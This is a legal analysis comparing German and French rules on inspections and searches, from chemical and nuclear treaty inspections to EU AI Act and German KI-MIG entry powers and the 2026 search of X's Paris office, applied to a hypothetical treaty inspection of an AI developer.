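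In France, a routine inspection starts without a judge's approval. The escort leader notifies the person who can grant access and explains the purpose and scope of the visit. If that person objects to all or part of it, or cannot be found, the inspection needs the same kind of court order. When a firm refuses a routine inspection, French law therefore requires a judge's approval before anyone enters, whereas German law does not.

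A firm that insists on a court order before admitting international inspectors may be committing an offence. The code punishes anyone who opposes or obstructs an international inspection with up to five years in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros, and it does not clearly exempt such a firm. The data protection rules, by contrast, punish opposition only once a judge has authorised the visit. A court could reconcile the code's two articles by holding that a firm commits no offence by using a procedure the code itself provides. Until a court does so, a cautious manager will admit the inspectors without an order.

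In one situation, the judge must invite the firm to comment before deciding. This happens when inspectors at a lower-risk plant ask to see other parts of the site to clear up an ambiguity and the firm refuses. The judge must also consider the inspectors' request and any alternative the escort leader has proposed. This procedure is fairer than the one for tax searches, and it is feasible because the inspectors are already on site and surprise no longer matters.

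The weakest part of the French scheme is the review available afterwards. In their December 2012 version, more than four years after *Ravon*, these articles still provided no appeal to the first president and did not require the order to mention any remedy. The firm would have to rely on general procedural law to contest the order on the facts. If a court found that this left no effective review, France would face much the same complaint as Mr Ravon's.

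A German judge thus asks whether facts suggest that a search will produce evidence, while a French judge asks whether the paperwork is genuine and within the treaty. The French approach makes it much more likely that France can keep its promise to other states, but it protects the firm mainly against impostors and mandates that go beyond the treaty. In Germany, however, no judge is involved if the inspectors only look around.

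### Nuclear inspectors

Nuclear safeguards, which verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, work differently because the EU states have transferred powers in this field. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the Commission sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites in Germany and France. They have access to all places, data and people as far as the checks require. The host state may have its representatives accompany the inspectors, provided this does not delay them.

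If an inspection is refused, Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to apply for an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then secure access. The judge in this procedure is not German or French, and the company cannot insist on Article 13(2) of the German Basic Law. This is the clearest example of a transfer of powers displacing the national rule.

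The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects sites in both countries, under agreements to which Euratom is a party. Germany, which has no nuclear weapons, accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material, while France, which has them, accepts IAEA inspections only for the civilian material it designates.

Both countries signed additional protocols in 1998, which took effect in 2004. The IAEA's model protocol gives inspectors "complementary access" to places beyond the declared material, normally with 24 hours' notice. Two hours' notice can be enough for buildings on a nuclear site they are already visiting. The state may send escorts, again as long as they do not delay the inspectors. The French protocol is narrower than the German one and mainly serves to detect secret programmes in countries without nuclear weapons.

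Germany passed an implementing act for its protocol in 2000. Such a statute is needed because complementary access can concern a workshop or university laboratory that holds no nuclear material and is outside the ordinary Euratom inspections. The Basic Law limits access to these sites as it does for chemical plants. Officials may help the inspectors look around under a clear statute, but they need a judge's order to force open cupboards in search of undeclared work.

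The model protocol partly allows for such obstacles. If the state cannot give the IAEA access to a place where the agency wants to take environmental samples, the state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request at neighbouring places or by other means.

### Managed access

Both treaties also let the host state show inspectors enough to answer their question while hiding what is irrelevant to it. This is called managed access. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex lists ways to do it in a challenge inspection:

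- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering displays, stored goods and equipment;
- logging off computers and turning off devices that show data;
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
- letting inspectors choose a certain number of rooms or buildings at random;
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to certain areas.

These measures work for chemical weapons because inspectors can detect physical evidence, such as a reactor or nerve agent residue, without reading anyone's files. An AI treaty could not simply copy the list, because inspectors would have little to inspect if a developer were allowed to log off its computers before they came in.

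French law lets the firm limit access in this way only to protect confidential information unrelated to the mandate, and only if the escort leader agrees. The leader must do everything reasonably possible to offer the inspectors an alternative. In Germany, a firm that keeps part of its site closed must show, by documents or other means, that it does not use that part for prohibited purposes. If the escort leader is not convinced, the firm must open it. In both countries a state official decides how much the firm may keep from the inspectors, although in France the firm can still make the official go to a judge.

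### The constitutional clause

Under Part X, the host state must allow the greatest degree of access in a challenge inspection, but it may take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures. The United States, whose constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, strongly influenced this clause. The clause also fits Article 13(2) of the Basic Law well.

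The clause was arguably necessary, because a government cannot promise access that its judges may forbid. Without it, several states would have had to choose between staying out of the treaty and breaking it. A state that gives less than full access must still make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means, and it may not use the clause to conceal a breach. There is also time for a judge to rule, since the state has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site.

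The clause can also be read as a ground for delay. Each state interprets its own constitution, and inspectors from The Hague are in no position to dispute a German or French court's ruling. A government that wanted to protect a guilty company could submit a weak search application to a judge, then express regret when the judge refused it. The ban on concealing a breach is of limited use here, because nobody can prove concealment without seeing inside the premises.

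German and French law leave fairly little room for this kind of abuse. A German escort leader's order takes effect at once, even if the firm sues, and a French judge must rule immediately on a short list of formal points. For these two countries the first reading is more convincing, at least on paper, but no challenge inspection has taken place that could confirm it.

The clause is most likely to matter in Germany, even if no one acts in bad faith. Another state might suspect a German company on the basis of intelligence it will describe only in general terms. The inspectors could still enter during business hours, look around and ask for records. But the regional court could not order a search without facts that point to evidence on the premises, and the state holding those facts may prefer to keep them secret. The treaty requires a state that requests an inspection to supply all appropriate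 information about its concern, but cannot force it to reveal its sources. Without a search, Germany would have to offer other evidence of its compliance.

Delay also does less harm in a chemical inspection than in other cases. While the parties negotiate access, officials and inspectors watch the site's exits, record the vehicles that leave and can inspect many of them. A company would struggle to remove a production line unnoticed, but in the same time it could delete test records or send a model abroad electronically.

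## Powers to enter AI companies under current law

Most officials who can enter an AI company in Germany or France today use powers that are not specific to AI. Tax and competition officials can search it like any other firm, as happened to Nvidia in 2023. Two entry powers made for AI have also existed since July 2026, one in EU law and one in German law. Both cover AI *systems*, which are finished products such as chatbots. For the *models* these systems run on, officials can demand documents and technical access but cannot enter the building.

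### The model and the chatbot

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the providers of these models.

Article 91 of the act lets the Commission require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate EU-wide risks from the most capable models. The office can bring in independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Since August 2026, a provider that refuses has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

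Neither article mentions premises. The Commission can adopt implementing acts on procedures for evaluations and fine proceedings, but these can only add detail to powers already in the AI Act. Since *Hoechst*, EU law has required a legal basis for any intervention in a company's private activities, and a procedural rule about evaluations would hardly be enough to authorise a raid.

The gap matters less than it might seem, because an evaluator with good access to a model learns far more than a visitor to a server hall. But the evaluator has to trust the company to connect the right model and send all the test records. Someone who doubts that it has would want to inspect the company's machines.

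The AI Act applies mainly to products that have reached the market. Its scope article, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers providers that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established. The Act largely does not cover a model that a company is still developing and may never release.

AI systems come under the EU's general rules on product safety checks, in Regulation 2019/1020. Article 14 lists the powers that national market surveillance authorities must have, including unannounced inspections and entry to any premises a company uses for its business in order to find breaches and obtain evidence. As the German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Marktüberwachung* explains, the regulation instructs member states to give these powers to particular authorities and does not do so itself.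 A state may let its authority use the powers directly or require it to apply to a court first, so EU law leaves room for both the German and the French approach.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to spell out how the Commission can inspect a company on site, which the original Act did not do. The EU published the amending regulation on 24 July 2026 and it entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

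The amendment makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, or belongs to the same group as the developer. The same applies to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and certain systems that banks or the police provide.

| What the company offers | Who supervises it | Can officials enter? |
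| --- | --- | --- |
| A general-purpose model | AI Office | No |
| A chatbot built on the company's own model | AI Office | Yes |
| An AI system inside a very large platform | AI Office | Yes |
| A system built on another company's model | Usually a national authority | Yes, under national law |

The new Article 75a lets AI Office inspectors enter the company's business premises in the EU. They may examine and copy books and data on any medium, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. They can also inspect remotely. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* also lists on-site inspections among the office's new powers.

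The AI Office must tell the national authority before an inspection, but it need not warn the company. It may also inspect without suspecting anything, because it needs reasonable grounds for suspicion only to open a formal investigation, and it may inspect before opening one. A company that refuses an inspection risks a fine, as well as a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it continues to refuse.

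Leading developers usually sell chatbots built on their own models, so the AI Office can enter their EU offices if it comes to inspect the chatbot. It may well learn a good deal about the model during the inspection. Article 75a restricts the use of what inspectors collect to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the regulation also contains the duties of model providers. On that wording, the office could use a test record from a chatbot inspection in a case about the model.

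It would be risky to plan an inspection for one purpose in order to look for evidence of something else. The office has to state the subject and purpose of each inspection, and the regulation's explanatory recitals forbid it to get around the limits of one power by relying on a related one. Deutsche Bahn won part of its case because Commission officials already knew about a separate suspicion when they arrived. A developer could make the same complaint if the inspection decision covered a chatbot's labelling but inspectors went straight to the model's safety tests.

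The wording on premises leaves another gap. Inspectors may enter premises in the EU "of the operator concerned", meaning a company with a particular role under the act, such as the system's provider or importer. If an American parent company is the provider and its Munich subsidiary only does research, the subsidiary could argue that its laboratory does not belong to the operator. The AI Office would reply that the general power in Regulation 2019/1020 covers any premises the operator *uses*. This seems reasonable, but the recital against getting around specific limits weakens the argument.

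### When does the AI Office need a judge?

Article 75a leaves it to national law whether an on-site inspection requires a judge's authorisation. If it does, the AI Office must apply for that authorisation, and it may also apply as a precaution.

As in *Roquette Frères*, the judge's role is limited. The judge reviews the coercive measures without seeing the office's file, but may ask the office why it suspects a breach.

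It is less clear when national law "requires" authorisation. On a narrow reading, it does so only when the company resists and the police have to help, as in competition cases. The reference to "coercive measures" supports this. On a broader reading, it does so whenever national officials would need a judge's authorisation for the same visit. In Germany, that would include any visit meant to find something the company is hiding, even if nobody resists. The broader reading fits the text slightly better, because the sentence refers to an inspection that requires authorisation, not to police assistance. If it is right, German companies would regain some of the protection they lack against the Commission's competition inspectors.

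Until a court decides, a careful inspector will ask for the order in advance. This is difficult for routine visits, because the AI Office may inspect without suspicion, but a judge may still ask for its grounds for suspicion. If it has none, the office can explain why it chose the company and what it wants to check, but it is doubtful that this would persuade a judge to let the police force a door.

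The office can also ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf. The national officials then act under their own law, so all the German or French rules apply.

### The German AI inspection law

Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming its AI authorities by almost a year. A ministry draft from September 2025 already gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, 2025). The cabinet adopted a bill on 11 February 2026 (Gleiss Lutz, *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Bundestag voted on the bill on 11 June, and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026).

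Germany's *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (KI-MIG) has been in force since 29 July 2026. It forms the main part of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026).

The Federal Network Agency is responsible unless the act names another authority. The financial supervisor BaFin covers AI in regulated financial services, and existing product authorities cover AI in the products they already check. None of them supervises the systems that EU law now reserves for the AI Office. A Munich start-up that sells a recruitment tool built on another developer's model would therefore deal with the Federal Network Agency, while that developer would deal with the AI Office, including for its own chatbot.

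Section 11 gives the German authorities the powers listed in Regulation 2019/1020. They may enter business premises during the usual operating and business hours, and at other times only to prevent urgent dangers to public safety and order. The section expressly restricts Article 13 of the Basic Law to this extent. The bill that the government sent to the Bundestag had the same wording.

### How the power measures up to the 1971 conditions

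Section 11 easily meets two of the Federal Constitutional Court's conditions for inspections without a judge's order. It expressly authorises officials to enter, and it limits ordinary visits to business hours. For visits outside those hours, the act uses the language of Article 13(7), so officials would have to show the urgent danger required by that provision.

The drafters also named Article 13, apparently for ordinary visits as well as night visits, whereas the chemical weapons bill named it only for the more intrusive powers. Naming it for ordinary visits avoids a dispute in court about whether a daytime inspection interferes with the right at all.

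The condition that a statute must make clear the purpose, object and scope of the visit is harder to satisfy. Section 11 states the purpose only by referring to an EU regulation, under which officials enter "to identify non-compliance and to obtain evidence". The reference alone should not invalidate section 11, since the constitutional judges accepted one in the painter's case. But there the chamber of crafts could inspect a workshop only to check one register, whereas the AI authorities enforce the whole AI Act, which has more than a hundred articles. A court would probably uphold section 11, because the Act describes the duties in detail, but require officials to name the duty they are checking.

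That would matter immediately, because many of the duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If officials visited the Munich start-up in January 2027 to see whether its risk management met those requirements, the visit could not be necessary to enforce them. They could, however, visit to check whether the tool used a prohibited practice, such as reading employees' emotions at work.

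EU law expressly provides for unannounced inspections. This should satisfy the Bavarian judges, who wanted the legislature to decide whether officials may arrive without warning.

### Searches under the same act

The words "to obtain evidence" go beyond what inspectors may do without a judge's order. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's 2025 order on deportations, officials conduct a search if they enter to find something they do not already know is there. An inspector who comes to look for a concealed test result therefore needs a judge's order. Section 11 does not mention this requirement, and refers to the general Market Surveillance Act for further details. The omission does not make the section invalid, because Article 13(2) of the Basic Law applies to searches whether or not a statute repeats it.

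Section 16 of KI-MIG provides another route. It applies the rules on regulatory offences and criminal procedure when an authority wants to fine a company for breaking the AI Act. Those rules allow searches, which require a judge's order except in urgent cases. The Federal Network Agency can therefore search as well as inspect, much as the competition authority can, but it has to open fine proceedings to search. The government did not expect many such proceedings. Its bill estimates that the agency would spend about 2,650 working hours a year on them, which is less than two full-time posts.

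If a company refuses an inspection, the Federal Network Agency can order it to admit the inspectors, but under the general rules of German administrative procedure an objection suspends such an order. KI-MIG removes this effect for BaFin and for some product authorities, including those that check medical devices, but not for the Federal Network Agency. The agency would have to declare its order immediately enforceable and give written reasons, and the company could ask an administrative court to restore the suspension. This procedure is sensible enough for a dispute about a chatbot label, but an authority that fears losing evidence would do better to go to a judge before it tries to enter.

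Section 11 also allows inspections through programming interfaces and lets the authorities use outside helpers, particularly for technical work. It does not require these helpers to be German or to work for a public body. An expert from a foreign AI safety institute could probably attend as a helper, under the agency's direction and with no powers of their own.

### France and its existing authorities

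In September 2025 the French government proposed dividing the supervision of AI systems among existing authorities. The DGCCRF, the economy ministry's consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate, would coordinate them. The data protection authority CNIL would supervise biometric systems, among other things, and the media regulator Arcom would handle some of the rules on AI-generated content. The plan depended on legislation. Officials who invoke the AI Act to enter a company's premises must be able to cite a French statute that grants them that power.

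Under France's consumer code, officials from the DGCCRF, the consumer protection authority, can ask for documents on business premises or apply for permission to search the premises and seize evidence, much as competition officials can. The CNIL, the data protection authority, can inspect any company that processes personal data, which includes practically every AI developer, though the company has a right to object.

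If each authority keeps its usual procedure for AI inspections, a company's right to refuse will depend on which authority inspects it. It could refuse the CNIL without penalty, but refusing DGCCRF officials what they may lawfully demand would be an offence. There is no obvious reason why the maker of a face recognition tool should have a stronger right to refuse entry than the maker of a chatbot. It would be simpler to use the CNIL model for all AI inspections, with a judge's authorisation in advance if evidence might disappear.

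For the best-known French developer, this hardly matters. Mistral builds its chatbot on its own models, so the AI Office supervises it.

### The search of X's Paris office

The most prominent search so far involving an AI product was part of a criminal investigation. On 3 February 2026, French police searched the Paris office of the social network X with staff from Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports this, citing the Paris prosecutors' office.

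Prosecutors had opened the investigation a year earlier, in early 2025, after complaints from members of parliament, according to Morales (2026) in *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*. It initially concerned suspected bias in X's algorithm. On 2 January 2026, two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, alerted prosecutors to thousands of non-consensual sexual deepfakes produced by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI provides on X. itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reports that the prosecutors added these facts to the existing case. By the time of the search, the investigation also covered Grok posts that denied the Holocaust.

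The rules for such a search depend on the stage of the case:

- If an offence has only just happened, police may search without the occupier's consent and without a judge. This is a *flagrancy* investigation and normally lasts eight days.
- In a *preliminary* investigation, which prosecutors lead, police need the occupier's written consent. Without it, a liberties judge can authorise the search, provided the suspected offence carries at least three years in prison.
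- In a *judicial* investigation, an investigating judge takes over from the prosecutors and can order searches without asking the liberties judge.

In February prosecutors were still handling the X case, and a year into the investigation they could hardly have treated it as flagrancy. The search must therefore have rested on either X's consent or a liberties judge's authorization. Consent seems unlikely, because X had publicly refused in July 2025 to hand over its recommendation algorithm.

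The three-year threshold limits which suspected offences can justify searching an AI company. The prosecutors noted that the deepfake offence carries two years in prison and a fine of 60,000 euros, which alone would not have allowed a liberties judge to authorise a search. French law raises the maximum to three years if someone publishes the image online, which just meets the threshold. Tampering with a data-processing system, an offence that fits the original suspicion about the algorithm, carries five years or more. If a developer breached only an administrative duty, such as by failing to report a dangerous test result, investigators could not carry out a criminal search unless parliament made the breach a sufficiently serious crime.

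As in tax cases, police can use a computer on the premises to reach data stored elsewhere. If they know beforehand that the data are abroad, they must follow the treaties that govern access. This limit matters for a company like X, which runs its platform from the United States.

### What Europol's staff could do

The search remained a national operation even though Europol was present. Under the EU treaties, only national authorities may use coercive measures, and Europol may act on a state's territory only in agreement with that state. Under Europol's founding regulation, as amended in 2022, its staff may attend a search at the request of the national police, exchange information and give forensic and technical help, but they may not carry out investigative measures themselves.

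A Europol specialist could explain to a French officer how to copy a server and could help analyse the copy, but the officer had to decide what to take. The company may find it hard to tell who is deciding, since the specialist sees much the same data either way, but who decides determines which law applies and whom the company can sue. International experts could accompany French police to an AI developer on the same terms, if French law allowed them to be there.

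### After the search

Prosecutors had summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. On 7 May they announced a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings) under formal investigation, which would make them suspects in the case and parties to it. If they do not appear when summoned, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation.

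*Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that in August Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, used a book announced for 2 September to call for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. That decision belongs to the investigating judges, not the prosecutors.

How the companies can challenge the search depends on that decision. Once a company is under formal investigation, it can ask the court of appeal's investigating chamber to annul the search. A company that is not charged has a different remedy, which parliament added to the code of criminal procedure in 2019. It must wait six months after the search and then apply within a year of learning about it. Reuters does not list a French subsidiary among the companies the prosecutors want to charge. If one occupied the Paris office, it could apply from August 2026 until about February 2027. Six months would be a long wait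 for an AI developer whose unreleased work was on the copied drives.

If similar images appeared today, the AI Office could inspect the same premises, because Grok runs on its provider's own model and is part of a very large platform. The Digital Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that make such images without reasonable safeguards. The ban does not displace criminal law, so French prosecutors could still open a criminal case, although no company may be punished twice for the same conduct. The two investigations could not simply share their files. The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so the prosecutors would probably have to conduct their own search to obtain the same records.

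## A worked case: treaty inspectors at an AI developer in Munich and in Paris

No treaty provides for international inspections of AI developers, and the entry powers that took effect in July 2026 belong to EU and German officials. But researchers have described what treaty inspectors would look for, in enough detail to apply German and French law to a hypothetical inspection.

### What inspectors would want to see

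*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm that a developer used its declared chips as it said it did, and that nobody is using undeclared chips. Their evidence could come from security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, power sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Interviews and whistleblower schemes need little preparation, but engineers have yet to build or test much of the hardware.

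Inspectors can check a chip count against power use. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.3 kilowatts, a hall with 10,000 chips should draw about 13 megawatts at full load. A meter reading of 17 megawatts would suggest either poor cooling or about 3,000 extra chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such estimates are difficult if a hall mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones.

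*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². An H100, the Nvidia chip the paper uses as a yardstick, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 69 hours. Counting the chips in a data hall therefore shows inspectors only its capacity. To find out how the chips have been used, they need the training logs, which record when a run took place, how many chips it used, which code it ran and how the model progressed.

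*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including records on request, reviews of training code, resident auditors and international search warrants. Visits to data centres are among the technically easiest methods. States could start these visits today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but the visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

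In November 2026 the general idea of outside checks had plenty of political support. On 9 November France, Britain, Japan and six other states signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and other companies. The developers promised to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that neither the United States nor China signed the declaration, and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

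The same month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a law requiring audits and evaluators inside the labs (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Martin and Kelly argued that independent auditors can check limits on frontier development (*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, 2026). On 30 November, the British prime minister called for an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

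Germany did not sign in Paris, but its chancellor had joined an appeal in September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could enable verification. This falls short of an inspectorate with staff and a mandate.

### One inspection under two laws

The imaginary case rests on these assumptions:

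- Germany and France have ratified a treaty that obliges developers to declare their chips and large training runs to an international inspectorate. Germany has not transferred sovereign powers to it under Article 24(1) of the Basic Law.
- Each country has passed an implementing statute that defines the purpose, object and scope of visits. Germany needs a new one because its AI inspection law, KI-MIG, serves only the EU's AI Act.
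- Both statutes borrow from the chemical weapons rules. A national escort accompanies the inspectors and gives all the orders. In Germany a lawsuit does not suspend those orders. In France a firm that objects to a routine visit can insist on a court order.
- For searches, the French statute uses the visit and seizure procedure. It also provides the appeals to the first president that the chemical weapons articles lacked.
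- The developer is a domestic company, managed locally, with its own server hall and 10,000 declared chips.

No court has ruled on a visit like this, so the answers in the table are inferences from the law on crafts, tax, competition and chemical inspections.

| Act | Judge before entry or access? | What the judge checks | What the firm can challenge, and when | Likely time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
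| Announced tour, Munich | No | Nothing beforehand | The escort's order, before or after the visit | Entry on the announced day; a full lawsuit may take years |
| Announced tour, Paris | Only if the firm objects | The mandate, the inspectors' papers, the limits of the treaty | The visit, by objecting; then the court order, within 15 days | A ruling the same day or soon after |
| Training logs, Munich | No, if the firm's staff fetch them | Nothing beforehand | The order to produce them, before or after complying | Hours to days if the firm complies |
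| Training logs, Paris | Only if the firm objects | Whether the treaty covers these logs | The request, by objecting; then the court order, within 15 days | A ruling the same day or soon after |
| Search with copying, Munich | Yes, except in urgent cases | Facts that point to a breach and to evidence on site; proportionality | The order, the search and the copying, normally afterwards | Days to obtain the order; months or years of review |
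| Search with copying, Paris | Yes | Whether the evidence supports the suspicion | The order and the conduct of the visit, within 15 days each | Days or weeks to obtain the order; months or years of appeals |

### The tour and the chip count

In Munich, the inspectors announce their visit, arrive on a weekday morning and walk along the racks with an employee and the German escort. They compare serial numbers with the firm's declaration and read the electricity meter. The visit meets the four conditions that the Federal Constitutional Court set in 1971 for business inspections, provided the statute mentions chip counts and power readings.

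The firm's best objection is that the visit is unnecessary. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a cheaper alternative, in which an employee shows the chips to the inspectors over a secure video link. A German court might ask why this would not be enough, since the inspectors would not have to enter. However, the same paper warns that software could replace the live video with a fake one of a compliant hall. A video link may be good enough to follow up an earlier visit, but probably not to replace the first one.

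Several chips usually sit inside one closed server, so an inspector who wants their serial numbers has to open it with tools. This is probably still an inspection, because the declared server is itself the object of the visit. But if inspectors suspect that an undeclared, locked storeroom next door contains more chips and want it opened for that reason, they are trying to find something the firm would hide, which is a search under German law.

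The two tasks that Baker and colleagues distinguish correspond fairly closely to the two German categories. Checking declared chips is mostly inspection, while looking for undeclared ones is mostly search. A treaty that relied on routine visits for both tasks would face difficulties under Article 13(2).

The firm in Paris can refuse the visit. The escort then goes to a judge, who checks whether the mandate is genuine and whether the treaty allows this visit to this hall. Because the tour is announced, a short delay does little harm unless the firm uses it to move chips. The treaty could allow portal monitoring, which would reduce that risk by having inspectors watch the doors and record what leaves, as in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

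The French statute should state that an objection is not an offence until the judge has ruled, a point the chemical weapons articles leave unclear.

### The request for training logs

During the tour, the inspectors ask for the logs of every training run in March. In Munich, they can obtain them without a judge if the statute covers training logs and an engineer exports them. The legal issue is now access to the logs' contents rather than entry to the building, because the logs may reveal how the developer trains its models. Article 12 of the Basic Law protects such trade secrets, so the request must be proportionate.

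The inspectors do not need to read everything. Scher describes an automated review in which software screens code and experiment records and reports only possible breaches, without showing the details to a human inspector. If such a tool worked reliably, a German court would probably expect the escort to use it, since it is milder than handing over the files. Scher also notes that it is difficult for the inspectors to be sure that the tool examined all the right code and that nobody tricked it.

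A developer might also hand over false logs. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could have part of the declared work repeated on separate, secured chips and compare the results. They would need the code, some of the training data and probably intermediate versions of the model's weights. Access to these goes well beyond reading a log, and a statute that mentioned only "records" would probably not cover it.

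If the firm in Munich refuses, the escort can order it to comply and threaten a fine. The firm can ask an administrative court for urgent relief, but it must produce the logs in the meantime unless the court suspends the order. Nobody may search an employee's computer for the logs without a judge's order.

In Paris the refusal brings in the judge, as with the tour, but only because the imaginary statute provides for it. In 2016 the Constitutional Council let competition officials demand documents without a judge because they could not take them by force. Parliament could therefore choose a stricter rule for firms, with a penalty for refusal and no court order. It would then have to consider that a firm which complies and is never sanctioned may, much like Mr Ravon, have no court in which to challenge a request it thinks was unlawful.

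The inspectors may also want to interview the engineers who ran the training. Scher suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. In Paris, the French escort would oversee it anyway, and given the Constitutional Council's 1999 decision on the International Criminal Court, the interview should not take place without an escort.

### The search after the refusal

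Suppose the meter shows 17 megawatts instead of 13, and the firm in each city still refuses to produce the March logs. In Paris, it refuses even after the judge has ruled against it. A few days later the inspectors return unannounced with the escort and police, enter the offices and copy several servers.

A German judge would have to authorise this beforehand. The refusal alone should not be enough, because a firm may refuse for many reasons, including a belief that the request goes too far. The meter reading helps the authority more, because an unexplained four megawatts is a concrete fact. Together with the missing logs, it probably meets the low threshold for a search. The order must state the suspected breach and the evidence sought, for instance "records of training runs in March and of chips not included in the declaration". An order for "all data on AI training" would invite a challenge.

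In the few days between the refusal and the search, the firm knows what the inspectors want and can delete it. The escort cannot claim urgency after letting those days pass. An authority that already has good grounds for suspicion would do better to apply for the order before it asks the firm for anything.

The French liberties judge examines much the same evidence. Judging by the tax and competition cases, one to twenty days may pass between the application and the visit. France could shorten the wait by letting the judge check only the inspectors' paperwork, as in a chemical challenge inspection. That check would probably not satisfy the Council's 1983 requirement that the judge verify concretely whether the application is well founded when inspectors will copy a developer's servers.

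Scher also raises the possibility of a warrant from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Germany would probably have to transfer powers under Article 24(1) to allow this, and this case assumes it has not done so. France would probably have to amend its constitution.

Copied files create a problem that does not arise in purely national searches. If a French court annuls the seizure after a year, the *Vinci* judgment entitles the firm to an assurance that officials have erased the copies. The French authorities cannot give that assurance if the inspectors took a copy to their headquarters in another country. A German court could not order that copy erased either, since international organisations usually have immunity from national courts.

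The escort should therefore keep the copies. The inspectors could read them in Munich or Paris and take away only their findings, at least until the time for an appeal has passed or a court has ruled. Both countries have precedents for holding material back, Germany in the Jones Day case and France in competition law. But the inspectorate may find this hard to accept, because it would depend on the host state to preserve evidence against one of the state's own companies.

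### A US laboratory, a cloud provider and a server abroad

If the Munich office is only a branch of a US laboratory, it probably cannot invoke Article 13, for the same reasons Jones Day could not. The inspection would be almost the same, because the implementing statute binds the escort whoever occupies the building. But if parliament passed a careless statute, such as one that allowed searches without a judge's approval, the branch could not invoke Article 13 to have it struck down. A branch in Paris should not have this problem.

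Perhaps more often, the developer does not own the hall. The inspectors can still count chips if the cloud provider lets them in. The provider can show who rented the chips and when, but it usually cannot tell the inspectors what the customer trained. They must go to the developer's office and make a separate request to find that out. The statute therefore has to impose duties on both companies.

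In Munich the cloud provider holds the right to the hall, so its consent is enough for a tour, unless the developer rents its own locked room there. The provider's consent should not be enough for inspectors to copy the developer's files. A German developer could object, as Volkswagen did, that the copying infringes its right to control information about itself. French law seems more favorable to the developer, since the Council stressed in 2022 that anyone with an interest in a document can challenge its seizure.

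The March logs might also be on a server in a third country. A French AI statute could copy the tax rule on files that staff can open from the premises. German law is less favorable to investigators, as the return of Jones Day's Belgian files suggests. A treaty works better than either national rule because, if the third country is also a member, the inspectorate can ask for the logs there, with that country's escort. Otherwise, the inspectors can get only what staff in Munich or Paris can open.

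### A visit without suspicion

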